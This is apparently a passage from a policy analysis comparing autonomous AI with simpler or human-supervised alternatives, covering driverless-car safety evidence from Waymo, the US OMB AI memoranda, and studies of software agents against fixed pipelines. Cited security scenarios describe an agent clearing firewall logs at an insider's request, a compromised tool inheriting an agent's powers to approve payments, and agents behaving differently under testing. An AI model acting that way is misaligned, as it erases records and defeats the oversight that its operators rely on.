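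The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper in August 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options for handling changes range from the manufacturer keeping its own records to the FDA authorising changes before they take effect. The agency also asked how manufacturers should detect changes in a model they don't own. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA proposes rating risk partly by how independently a function acts, from giving information to fully autonomous action. The discussion paper changes no policy, and comments closed on 19 October.

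Even in a new application, the maker of the order-sending assistant would not normally have to show that patients do better when the assistant sends the orders than when a clinician approves them first.

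## Automated driving: the requirement to be safer than human drivers

Some governments ask for driverless cars to be compared with human drivers. The idea appeared early in Germany, in the rules of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of 14 appointed by the transport minister and led by a former constitutional judge. Under its second rule, licensing automated systems is unjustifiable unless they promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". The commission added that if the balance is positive, accidents that engineers can't prevent are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

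The rule requires only a promise of less harm, not proof, and it doesn't specify which human drivers or cars to compare against. The comparison could include both a drunk driver in a 20-year-old car and a sober one in a new car with automatic braking. The commission thought that introducing automated cars might be a moral duty if they could prevent enough harm, but that better overall safety could not by itself justify forcing people to use them.

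### British, European and American rules

Britain chose a more demanding human standard. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles that will make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that aim for better road safety overall. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), and the consultation on it closed in September, according to the law firm CMS.

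The department argues that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Britain's draft would therefore require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a good driver, while Germany's rule requires them to be safer than drivers in general. Which is stricter depends on how much safer good drivers are than average, and neither document gives an estimate.

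The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, but decided against it. For years, British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. Some police forces' collision records are also unreliable, and the figures would arrive only after officials had authorised the car. Officials will instead look at behaviour, including vehicle control, anticipation of hazards and obedience to traffic rules. They assume that cars which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but it makes good behaviour a surrogate endpoint. Cars could behave well without being as safe as careful drivers, just as a cancer drug can shrink tumours without extending patients' lives.

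A draft United Nations regulation sets nearly the same standard, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The European Union generally applies UN vehicle regulations, and this one would take effect in early 2027 if adopted. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping, under which a careful and competent driver would be someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

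The main proposal in the United States, the SELF DRIVE Act, would not require manufacturers to compare their automated vehicles with human drivers. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The text that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require each manufacturer to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system will not present "an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The safety case must cover sensors, hazard analysis and crash avoidance. Smart Cities Dive reported that, under an earlier draft, manufacturers could certify their own safety cases and no state could ban the sale of a car that had one. A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, according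 to Congress Docket (2026).

One clause would still make comparison easier by requiring manufacturers to report their automated mileage every quarter for five years. Outsiders could then calculate crash rates for every company, not only those that choose to publish.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is also moving towards tests of behaviour. It wants to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September, promises the first federal standards for what an automated vehicle must be able to do.

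### The miles needed for proof

Suppose a regulator wanted proof that a car kills no more people than human drivers do before anyone could ride in it. Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, worked out in 2016 how far the car would have to drive. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If the car is exactly as dangerous as they are, the expected number of deaths in N miles is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ × N, and the chance of no deaths at all is e raised to minus that number. For 95% confidence, the fleet has to go far enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

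N = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths, whoever is at fault. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

Driving those distances would only show that the car is no worse than human drivers. By a rough calculation, if the car really is 10% safer, the manufacturer would need about 25 billion miles of driving for even a 50% chance of proving that it is safer.

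Less severe outcomes are far more common, so they need far fewer miles. The table applies the same formula to the human crash rates that the robotaxi company Waymo uses for the cities where it operates. (These rates count vehicles in crashes, while the death rate counts people killed nationwide, so the rows are only roughly comparable.)

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one for 95% confidence |
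|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.68 | 1.8 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million |

A modest test fleet could therefore produce good evidence on injuries within a year or two, but the cars would have to be driverless. If a test driver brakes whenever the car makes a mistake, the crash record measures the car and driver together, as in the trials of prescribing software that clinicians could overrule. Simulations and test tracks help, but some people will have to share the road with the car before anyone has proof from real roads.

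### The cost of waiting

A year later Kalra and another colleague, Groves, argued that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, cites RAND's modelling when asked why it doesn't wait until the technology is mature. According to Waymo's summary, the researchers compared releasing cars that crash slightly less than people do with waiting many years for cars that crash much less, and found that earlier release prevented more injuries.

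A hypothetical example illustrates the argument for releasing automated cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the 2022 death rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles, or about 43,000 deaths. Suppose automated cars could take over a tenth of those miles, on which human drivers would kill 4,300 people a year. Cars that are 10% safer would save 430 of those lives each year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 3,870. If the 90% safer cars will be ready in ten years either way, releasing the 10% safer cars now would save 4,300 lives over the decade without reducing the number saved later.

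The benefit of early release depends on whether it changes when the better cars arrive. If experience on the road brings them forward by a year, early release saves another 3,440 people. But if a series of crashes turns the public against automated cars and delays the better ones, each year of delay results in 3,440 more deaths. A delay of about 15 months would cancel the benefit of releasing early.

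The argument also depends on the first cars being 10% safer, which nobody could have shown in advance without billions of miles of driving. If they were 10% more dangerous, 4,300 more people would die over the same decade, unless someone noticed and stopped the rollout. As with unmet need in health care, waiting does harm, so the RAND argument is a good argument against demanding near-perfection, but it doesn't justify releasing a large fleet on a guess that it is safer. It best supports starting with a small driverless fleet and expanding it as evidence on injuries comes in.

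### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's fleet grew in roughly this way, and its researchers have published comparisons with human drivers since the fleet was small. The first two crash studies in the table passed peer review. The company calculated the later figures with the same methods and published them on its website.

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
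| Crash study, 2024 | 7.1 million | 80% in injury crashes, 55% in crashes reported to police |
| Crash study, 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% in crashes with a serious injury or death |
| Website, to March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% in crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% in injury crashes |
| Website, to June 2026 | 270 million | 95% and 82% |
| Insurance study, 2024 | 3.8 million | 76% in property damage claims, no injury claims |
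| Later insurance study | 25.3 million | 88% in property damage claims, 92% in injury claims |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the first study, and the Department for Transport cites the second in support of its draft.

The 94% reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99% because of chance, assuming the human figure is exact. The estimate for all injury crashes is more precise because it compares about 156 crashes with an expected 863. Its 95% interval is roughly 79% to 85%.

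Nearly half of the reduction came at intersections, where human drivers would have had 340 injury crashes with other vehicles over the same distance and Waymo had 13. The reduction in front-to-rear collisions was much smaller, from 139 to 73, probably because cautious driving does little to prevent being hit from behind. The reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were 93%, 86% and 82% in the figures to June that Waymo published in September. These figures are relevant to the British draft, under which a lower total should not come with a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.

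All these figures count crashes regardless of fault. A journalist reviewed 38 serious Waymo crashes for Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* and concluded that a large majority were not the car's fault.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo knows its own mileage and crashes exactly, so nearly all the difficulty is in estimating the crash rate of human drivers for comparison. Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Then it weights each part of a city by its own cars' mileage there, because a mile in a crowded centre is riskier than a mile in a suburb.

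The calculation counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashes per mile with national crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

Finally, the company adjusts for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates make up 32% of the total. This raises the human rate from about 2.7 to 3.9 per million miles. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%.

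The human benchmark still varies a great deal between cities. On Waymo's weighting, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.42 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are 0.70 and 0.91. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ. Even if the San Francisco benchmark were double the true human rate, the reduction there would be about 81%.

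### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). This choice of roads doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the benchmark covers the same areas, but it limits where the result applies. The cities have almost no snow, and the results don't cover freeways, where the evidence from 2026 is less favorable. Claims Journal reported that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

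Waymo's staff wrote the main crash studies, which is a fair worry too. But federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it publishes the data outsiders need to repeat the calculations. The insurance studies, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, add a different kind of check, because people who think a robotaxi has hurt them have good reason to make a claim whatever the company reports.

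The evidence is weakest on deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its best substitute is a set of simulations that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these are the company's own simulations, and they reconstruct crashes that humans caused, so they can't include a kind of fatal crash that only a computer would cause.

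Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that Waymo would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was about as safe as human drivers. At 50,000 trips a week, that would take about 20 years. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles every three months, so it would cover that distance in a year and a half.

The growth in mileage also eases the problem of evidence decay. Waymo's totals pool every version of its software, so the average could still look good after a bad update. But between March and June 2026, the number of injury crashes avoided rose by 134. With that much driving, a few months of results should be enough to detect a large rise in injuries after an update, if the company published them by version.

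Two other objections matter less. One is that the cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. However, crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%, and airbags go off whether or not the seat is occupied. The other is that driverless cars may increase traffic, and therefore crashes. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes rose, but this understates its case. At 18% of the human crash rate, more than five driverless miles would have to replace each mile that people now drive before crashes rose.

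A more serious gap is that crash counts leave out some kinds of harm. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and NHTSA has told the industry to keep its cars out of the way of emergency crews. Crash statistics miss a car that illegally passes a school bus unless it hits a child, and they miss one that blocks an ambulance even if the delay kills the patient. The behaviour tests that regulators in both countries are planning could catch such faults early, but crash rates are still needed to show whether good behaviour makes roads safer.

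Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the safety of other companies' vehicles, just as a trial of one company's eye-screening software is weak evidence about a rival's. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it compares only the mix of crash types, not crash rates, because it doesn't use mileage data.

### The driver in a newer car

Even a perfect comparison with existing traffic would leave out a good alternative, which is a human driving a new car with automatic emergency braking and other driver assistance. Most new cars come with these features, and this less autonomous option costs far less than a fleet of robotaxis. Koopman complains that the average benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars without the latest safety features, while Waymo's cars are new. Some of the robotaxi's advantage might therefore come from the vehicle.

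The larger insurance study tested this by comparing Waymo with all drivers and, separately, with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, a group meant to capture modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the drivers of these newer cars.

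Those figures look almost the same as the 88% and 92% for all drivers, but together they show what the newer cars were worth. If all drivers make 100 claims over some distance, the results imply:

| Claims over the same distance | All drivers | Drivers of newer cars | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 100 | about 86 | 12 |
| Injury | 100 | about 80 | 8 |

Replacing the average car with a newer one removes about 20 of every 100 injury claims, and replacing the newer car with a Waymo robotaxi removes about 72 more. Comparing Waymo with all drivers attributes all 92 to the robotaxi, including the 20 that a newer car would have removed. The X-ray example contains the same error, but here it changes little because full automation accounts for most of the reduction.

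According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes but does little at junctions, where robotaxis have their largest safety advantage. If every car in the human benchmark had this braking and it halved front-to-rear injury crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 863 to about 793, and Waymo's 156 would still be 80% lower.

This is good evidence, but the newer-car group is an imperfect stand-in. Its drivers may differ from other people in age or income, and some will have switched the assistance off. The cars are now at least five years old, and assistance has presumably improved since. The group also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't meet British law's standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo has compared its system's collision avoidance with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver, but it says nobody has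 the mileage data to work out real crash rates for such drivers. RoSPA, a British safety charity, warns that overall comparisons can hide these differences between drivers.

The missing data may not change the conclusion about injuries. Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.71 per million miles, compared with 3.91 for the average driver, so careful drivers in good cars would have to be more than five times as safe as average to match it. That would be a remarkable difference, though possible on quiet roads in daylight. For a system only 20% better than average, the choice of comparator would determine whether it counted as safer, since people in newer cars already make about 20% fewer injury claims.

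None of this isolates the effect of autonomy, because the software and sensors in a robotaxi are very different from those in an assisted car. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare the same system with and without a person in charge. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that took a step in this direction. The study compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, automated cars with a human supervisor, and driverless cars from Waymo and its former competitor Cruise.

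Comparisons of supervised and unsupervised cars can mislead, because companies tend to use supervisors where the system is least proven. In July 2026, Waymo was putting supervisors in its new Hyundai cars while preparing to remove them from cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Supervised cars could easily have more crashes simply because the system is newer to that model or city. A fairer study would compare the same model of car on the same streets in the last months with a supervisor and the first months without one.

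The result might not matter much for a taxi company, since a robotaxi with a paid supervisor costs at least as much to run as an ordinary taxi. It would matter more for private cars, where the owner is an unpaid supervisor. A manufacturer that wanted to sell a car without a steering wheel could then be asked to show that the car crashes less than it would if the owner could take over.

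## The US federal rule on showing that AI beats the alternatives

For about a year, a federal rule required US agencies, in some cases, to show that their AI was better than the alternatives. That is more than Congress now proposes to ask of driverless cars. Young (2024) set out the rule in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which officials usually call M-24-10. Shalanda Young was then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run.

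The rule covered AI whose output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action affecting people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet a list of minimum practices or stop using the AI. Intelligence agencies and AI in national security systems were exempt.

### The benefit test in M-24-10

Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment and test the AI in conditions close to real use. Someone who had not helped to develop the system then had to review the results. The assessment had to state the expected benefit, such as lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to life, and ideally put a number on it. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the risks", the agency should not use the AI.

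This part of the test is closer to licensing than to HTA, because a system's benefits can far outweigh its risks even when another way of doing the job works better. Young asked for a comparison only where an agency couldn't measure the benefit. In that case, the agency's analysis should show that AI was "better suited" to the task than "alternative strategies".

It is odd to ask for a comparison only when benefits can't be quantified, since numbers make options easier to compare. Young may have assumed that a figure such as a shorter wait already implies a comparison with the previous wait. But an agency could report that figure without considering any other way to shorten the wait, such as a simpler form.

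The requirement to compare AI with the alternatives was also weaker than the rest of the test. Agencies "must" document the expected benefit, but their analysis only "should" show that AI was better suited. Independent reviewers had to make sure that the benefits outweighed the risks, but they did not have to check the comparison.

The clause also didn't require agencies to compare more autonomous AI with less autonomous AI. M-24-10 defined AI to include systems that are fully autonomous, partly autonomous or not autonomous. Software that drafts a decision for an official and software that issues the decision itself both counted as AI, so an agency could show that AI was better than paperwork without showing which of the two to use. A separate practice required agencies to identify the decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight, but it didn't require them to compare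 results with and without that oversight.

### What survives in M-25-21

In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the rule with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). M-25-21 merged the two categories of AI into one, "high-impact" AI, and kept the impact assessment, which must now describe the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes".

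| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI compared with | Alternative strategies | Existing agency processes |
| Which uses need the comparison | Those whose benefit can't be measured | All high-impact uses |
| What the agency should show | AI is better suited | The expected benefit, with no duty to do better |
| Benefits and risks | Don't use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | An official signs to accept the risk |
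| Choosing a human instead of AI | Required for AI affecting rights, where practicable | No requirement |

Agencies must therefore still make the comparison, and now in more cases, but they no longer have to show that AI is better than the alternatives. An assessment could report that the AI is slower and more expensive than the current process and still be complete. An independent reviewer from the same agency comments on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk sees those comments before signing. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply with the minimum practices.

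Dropping the human option affects evidence as well as choice. An agency can compare the AI with a human process only while some people still use that process, and it must allow for the fact that those people chose it. M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices, although a pilot is the best time to make the comparison because the old process is still running.

### A benefits office under both rules

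In this invented example, an office that decides benefit claims has four options:

| Way of deciding claims | Average wait | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Current process | 30 days | 40 |
| Shorter form, no AI | 20 days | 35 |
| AI drafts, official approves | 14 days | 25 |
| AI decides alone | 12 days | 38 |

Suppose the office wants the AI to decide alone. Under M-24-10, the office could measure the benefit, an 18-day cut in waiting, so the "better suited" clause would not apply. Under M-25-21, it would report that the AI is 18 days faster than the current process and makes two fewer mistakes per 1,000 claims. Neither rule would require it to mention that keeping the official's approval would still cut the wait by 16 days and prevent another 13 wrong decisions.

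But suppose the office first adopts the drafting version and later wants to remove the official. That would probably be a "significant modification", which M-25-21 defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The assessment has to provide for reassessment after such a change. By then the existing process would be AI with an official's approval, so the office would have to report that removing the official saves two days and adds 13 wrong decisions per 1,000.

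The newer wording therefore produces a fair comparison of autonomy when an agency automates in steps, but not when it goes straight from paper to full automation. In either case, the responsible official could see unfavorable figures and sign anyway.

### Why OMB checks procedure

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, call the two memoranda "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into steps that very different agencies can follow. (Friedler worked in the Biden White House and contributed to the first memorandum.) Federal AI ranges from software for detecting invasive bullfrogs to software for assessing veterans' risk of suicide, and OMB has one technical office for all of it. That office can check whether an agency has completed an assessment but probably lacks the expertise to judge whether it is right. The requirements therefore deal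 mostly with procedure and leave the substance to the agencies.

Friedler and Selbst offer two plausible explanations for the change to the benefit clause, without choosing between them. M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10, so OMB may simply have cut explanations that agencies no longer needed. Or the new administration may not have thought it important to use AI only where it is clearly superior. Whatever the intention, the change fairly clearly weakens a sceptical official's position. In 2024, when a task had no measurable benefit, that official could at least object that nobody had shown AI to be better suited to it. Now the agency only has to describe how AI compares.

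Canada instead has agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score. A higher score brings more requirements and approval at a higher level. The Treasury Board, the Canadian counterpart of OMB, has to approve the riskiest systems, so a body outside the agency can refuse them. Canada also publishes the assessments. As Friedler and Selbst describe it, the score reflects the risks and what the agency has done to reduce them, so it doesn't test whether AI beats the alternatives either.

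### Extensions, waivers and withdrawals

M-24-10 had little time to take effect. The 2024 inventory listed 1,757 AI uses at 37 agencies, 227 of which affected rights or safety, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. Burgan, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, writes that OMB gave 206 of the 227 an extension of up to a year. The impact assessment was among the practices agencies most often asked to postpone. OMB replaced the rule four months after the deadline, so at most 21 uses on the public list ever had to meet every requirement.

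The federal chief information officer gave a more positive account in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), writing that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%, and that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". The percentages may well be right, because an extension could cover a single missing practice, but "in select cases" understates the number of extensions, which covered 206 of the 227 uses (91%).

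Outsiders can't tell from the inventories whether any of those assessments compared AI with something else. In its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB told agencies to list each system's expected benefits and say whether they had done an assessment, but the form had no field for alternatives. The form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has no such field either. In 2024, OMB also asked whether the AI could take significant actions without direct human involvement. It dropped that question in 2025, so the inventory no longer identifies the most autonomous systems.

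Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with M-25-21. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, and some didn't reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs, which had 90 high-impact uses in operation, retired four others or moved them back to development. The State Department retired one that had been in a pilot. Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services had not posted updates.

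A duty to comply or stop can evidently lead agencies to switch systems off, but FedScoop attributes none of these withdrawals to a finding that another method worked better. An agency can also escape the duty by reclassifying a system as not high-impact, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with its records management software and the Department of Energy did with two Microsoft Copilot tools. FedScoop found only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had used it to excuse a document search tool from independent review, even though the department didn't class the tool as high-impact.

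Classification also affects hiring. In August 2026, the government's personnel office said that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably doesn't need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Treating support more leniently than decisions makes some sense, because the systems that decide alone are then the most likely to face the assessment. But an agency could describe software as support even when its staff accept nearly everything the software suggests. American radiologists always had the final say over computer-aided detection, yet it cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year without finding more cancers.

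The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has mostly reported more basic problems. The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one, MeriTalk reported. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO urged agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), it recommended that the Defense Department define who is responsible for what in overseeing its uses of AI. The department reported 378 uses and doesn't have to list them publicly. GAO would be well placed to check agencies' comparisons of AI with the alternatives, since it gains nothing when an agency adopts AI. It could start by reading a random sample of completed impact assessments and counting how many named a realistic alternative.

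### Advice from five countries

Organisations outside government have advice instead of a rule. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. For repetitive tasks, the agencies advise organisations to consider "a full spectrum of solutions", some of which may carry less risk than an AI agent. One is to stop doing the task if it has little value. That is a good option to include in the comparison, and a supplier of agents is unlikely to suggest it.

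The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should increase access and autonomy in stages, with human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences. One of their many recommendations to developers is to evaluate systems "across different levels of autonomy". This comes closer than either OMB memorandum to the fair test, which compares the same model with and without supervision. But the evaluation is meant to help people understand performance and risk, and an organisation that finds no advantage in a higher level of autonomy can still choose it.

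Limiting agents to low-risk tasks partly makes up for weak evidence. The guidance warns that current evaluations only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during testing. If an organisation can't trust its own comparison, it is sensible to use agents where mistakes do little harm.

However, the organisation has to judge for itself what is low-risk, and one of the guidance's scenarios shows how easily it could get this wrong. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that would be low-risk on its own but is connected to the agent, inherits the agent's powers, and approves payments without setting off an alarm.

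### What advice can do without an assessor

Such advice is quick and cheap to issue, and it can cover thousands of uses that no assessment body would get to review. A manager who has doubts about an agent but is under pressure to buy one can cite six government agencies when asking whether a simpler option would do. A customer or insurer could also write the guidance into a contract, which would give someone outside the organisation a reason to check that it is followed.

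The requirement to compare AI with the alternatives has much less effect when an organisation has already decided to use AI. NICE has outsiders check a company's evidence, but a federal agency that wants an AI system writes the assessment, supplies the reviewer and accepts the risk itself. A company following the cyber agencies' guidance doesn't have to write anything down. Such organisations can choose a weak comparator without lying. German app makers also choose their own comparator, and most chose a waiting list.

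OMB could fix part of this without doing the assessments itself. It could add a field to the inventory where agencies report which alternatives they compared, including the same AI with a person approving its decisions, and what the results were. Some agencies would fill it in badly, but journalists, auditors and rival suppliers could then see which agencies had made no comparison.

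## Software agents compared with scripts, assistants and human review

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) proposes a form, the Agency Justification Record, on which developers would justify using a software agent instead of something simpler. They would fill it in before choosing a design and keep it so that others could later see their reasons.

### The Agency Justification Record

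Under the proposal, a task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of the steps in advance.
- The work depends on free text or other untidy information that defeats fixed rules.
- The system has to act in other systems, such as a booking database, and not just produce text.
- Somebody can check progress along the way and notice when the work is going wrong.
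- The developers can limit the harm, for example with approvals or reversible actions.
- The developers say in advance how much better than the baseline the agent has to be, and how they will measure it.

A task is unsuitable for an agent, however many criteria it meets, if a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, if nobody can verify the outcome, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. The same applies if the developers want several agents because the design looks neat, without any demonstrated gain.

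Arora and colleagues give two hypothetical examples. In the first, a group of agents prepares patients to leave hospital. One reconciles medication lists, one deals with insurers and bookings, and one drafts the patient's instructions, while a coordinating agent passes conflicts to clinicians. This system meets all six criteria. Its target is to cut discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. In the second, an agent comments on programmers' proposed code changes. It fails four criteria because the steps are predictable, the rules are explicit, the agent only reads code, and the likely gain is small. A single prompt to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would be enough.

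The hospital agent isn't allowed to do much alone, so approving it is consistent with rejecting an agent in an office where mistakes do little harm. The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists, but it needs a clinician's approval for the discharge instructions and may never sign a discharge order. The test in the record is therefore whether the hospital needs an agent, given that a clinician must approve the instructions.

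The 20% target compares the agent with the current manual process, although a fixed workflow using the same language model might cut delays just as much. Ninety patients are also too few to test reliably whether the agent meets the target. If 30% of discharges are delayed now, an agent that changed nothing would appear to meet it about one time in ten, and an agent that really cut delays by 20% would miss it about half the time.

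Nobody has yet tested the record on a real project. Arora and colleagues developed it with advice from two senior practitioners and say validation is the next step. As with the federal impact assessments, the people who want the system would fill in the record. Outsiders would often have little other evidence. Arora and colleagues cite an index in which 25 of 30 deployed agents had no disclosed internal safety evaluation.

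### Least agency

Security specialists have a similar principle, called "least agency". In December 2025 OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its first list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes least agency as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The security company ThreatLocker describes it as avoiding unnecessary autonomy, particularly where agentic behaviour adds no value. ThreatLocker's wording is close to comparative justification, since an agent adds value only if it does better than something simpler.

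A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance illustrates the security argument. A company gives an agent broad access to its computers so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, whereas a script that could only install patches could not have altered the logs.

Developers of language models give much the same advice for reasons of cost. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends starting with the simplest solution and adding complexity "only when it demonstrably improves outcomes". Anthropic earns money when customers use its models more, so this advice is not a sales pitch. Many companies already seem to work this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 case studies used workflows with predefined steps, and that 68% of deployed agents ran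 for fewer than ten steps before a person intervened.

### Agents against fixed pipelines

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the next step, from agents, in which the model's output determines it. The same model can be used in either, so researchers can run a fair test of this kind of autonomy quite cheaply.

For some time, few papers on new agents compared them with simple alternatives. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues examined agents for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Elaborate agents did no better than simple alternatives such as running the model again when its code failed a test, and costs for similar accuracy differed by a factor of almost 100. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper on a new agent that had tried most of these alternatives. They acknowledged that elaborate agents might do better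 on harder problems.

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs on 19 tasks, from scheduling meetings to calculating tax. All the designs used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and the pipeline and the agent had the same tools.

| Design | Average score (out of 1) | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| Agent chooses the steps | 0.56 | $1.66 |
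| One call to the model, basic prompt, no tools | 0.47 | $0.44 |

The agent did better on seven of the 19 tasks, mostly by small margins. A single call with a carefully written prompt also averaged 0.56, although it could not replace the agent on tasks that require tools.

The pipelines had an advantage because engineers tuned them over about six weeks, while the agent got a default prompt. If a pipeline takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, its saving of 96 cents per 100 tasks in running costs would pay for that time after about 208,000 tasks. If each wrong answer also costs $1 to fix, the pipeline saves another $8 per 100 tasks and breaks even at about 22,000 tasks. A company with a few hundred tasks a year might sensibly choose the less accurate agent.

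AI may remove much of that engineering work. Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model write the pipelines for eight of the tasks. The best method averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for pipelines that people wrote and 0.44 for the agent. On three tasks the model wrote an ordinary program with no language model in it, which may work only because the test questions follow a pattern. This is still an attractive compromise, because the AI makes its choices once, when it writes the program, and a person can read the program before anyone relies on it.

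### A script and an agent in one clinic

A Brazilian breast clinic provided a smaller but more realistic test. Its doctor used to download patients' scan reports by hand from a laboratory's website. For *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a script and an agent to do this, and ran both twice, a week apart, on the same 69 patients.

| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
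|---|---|---|
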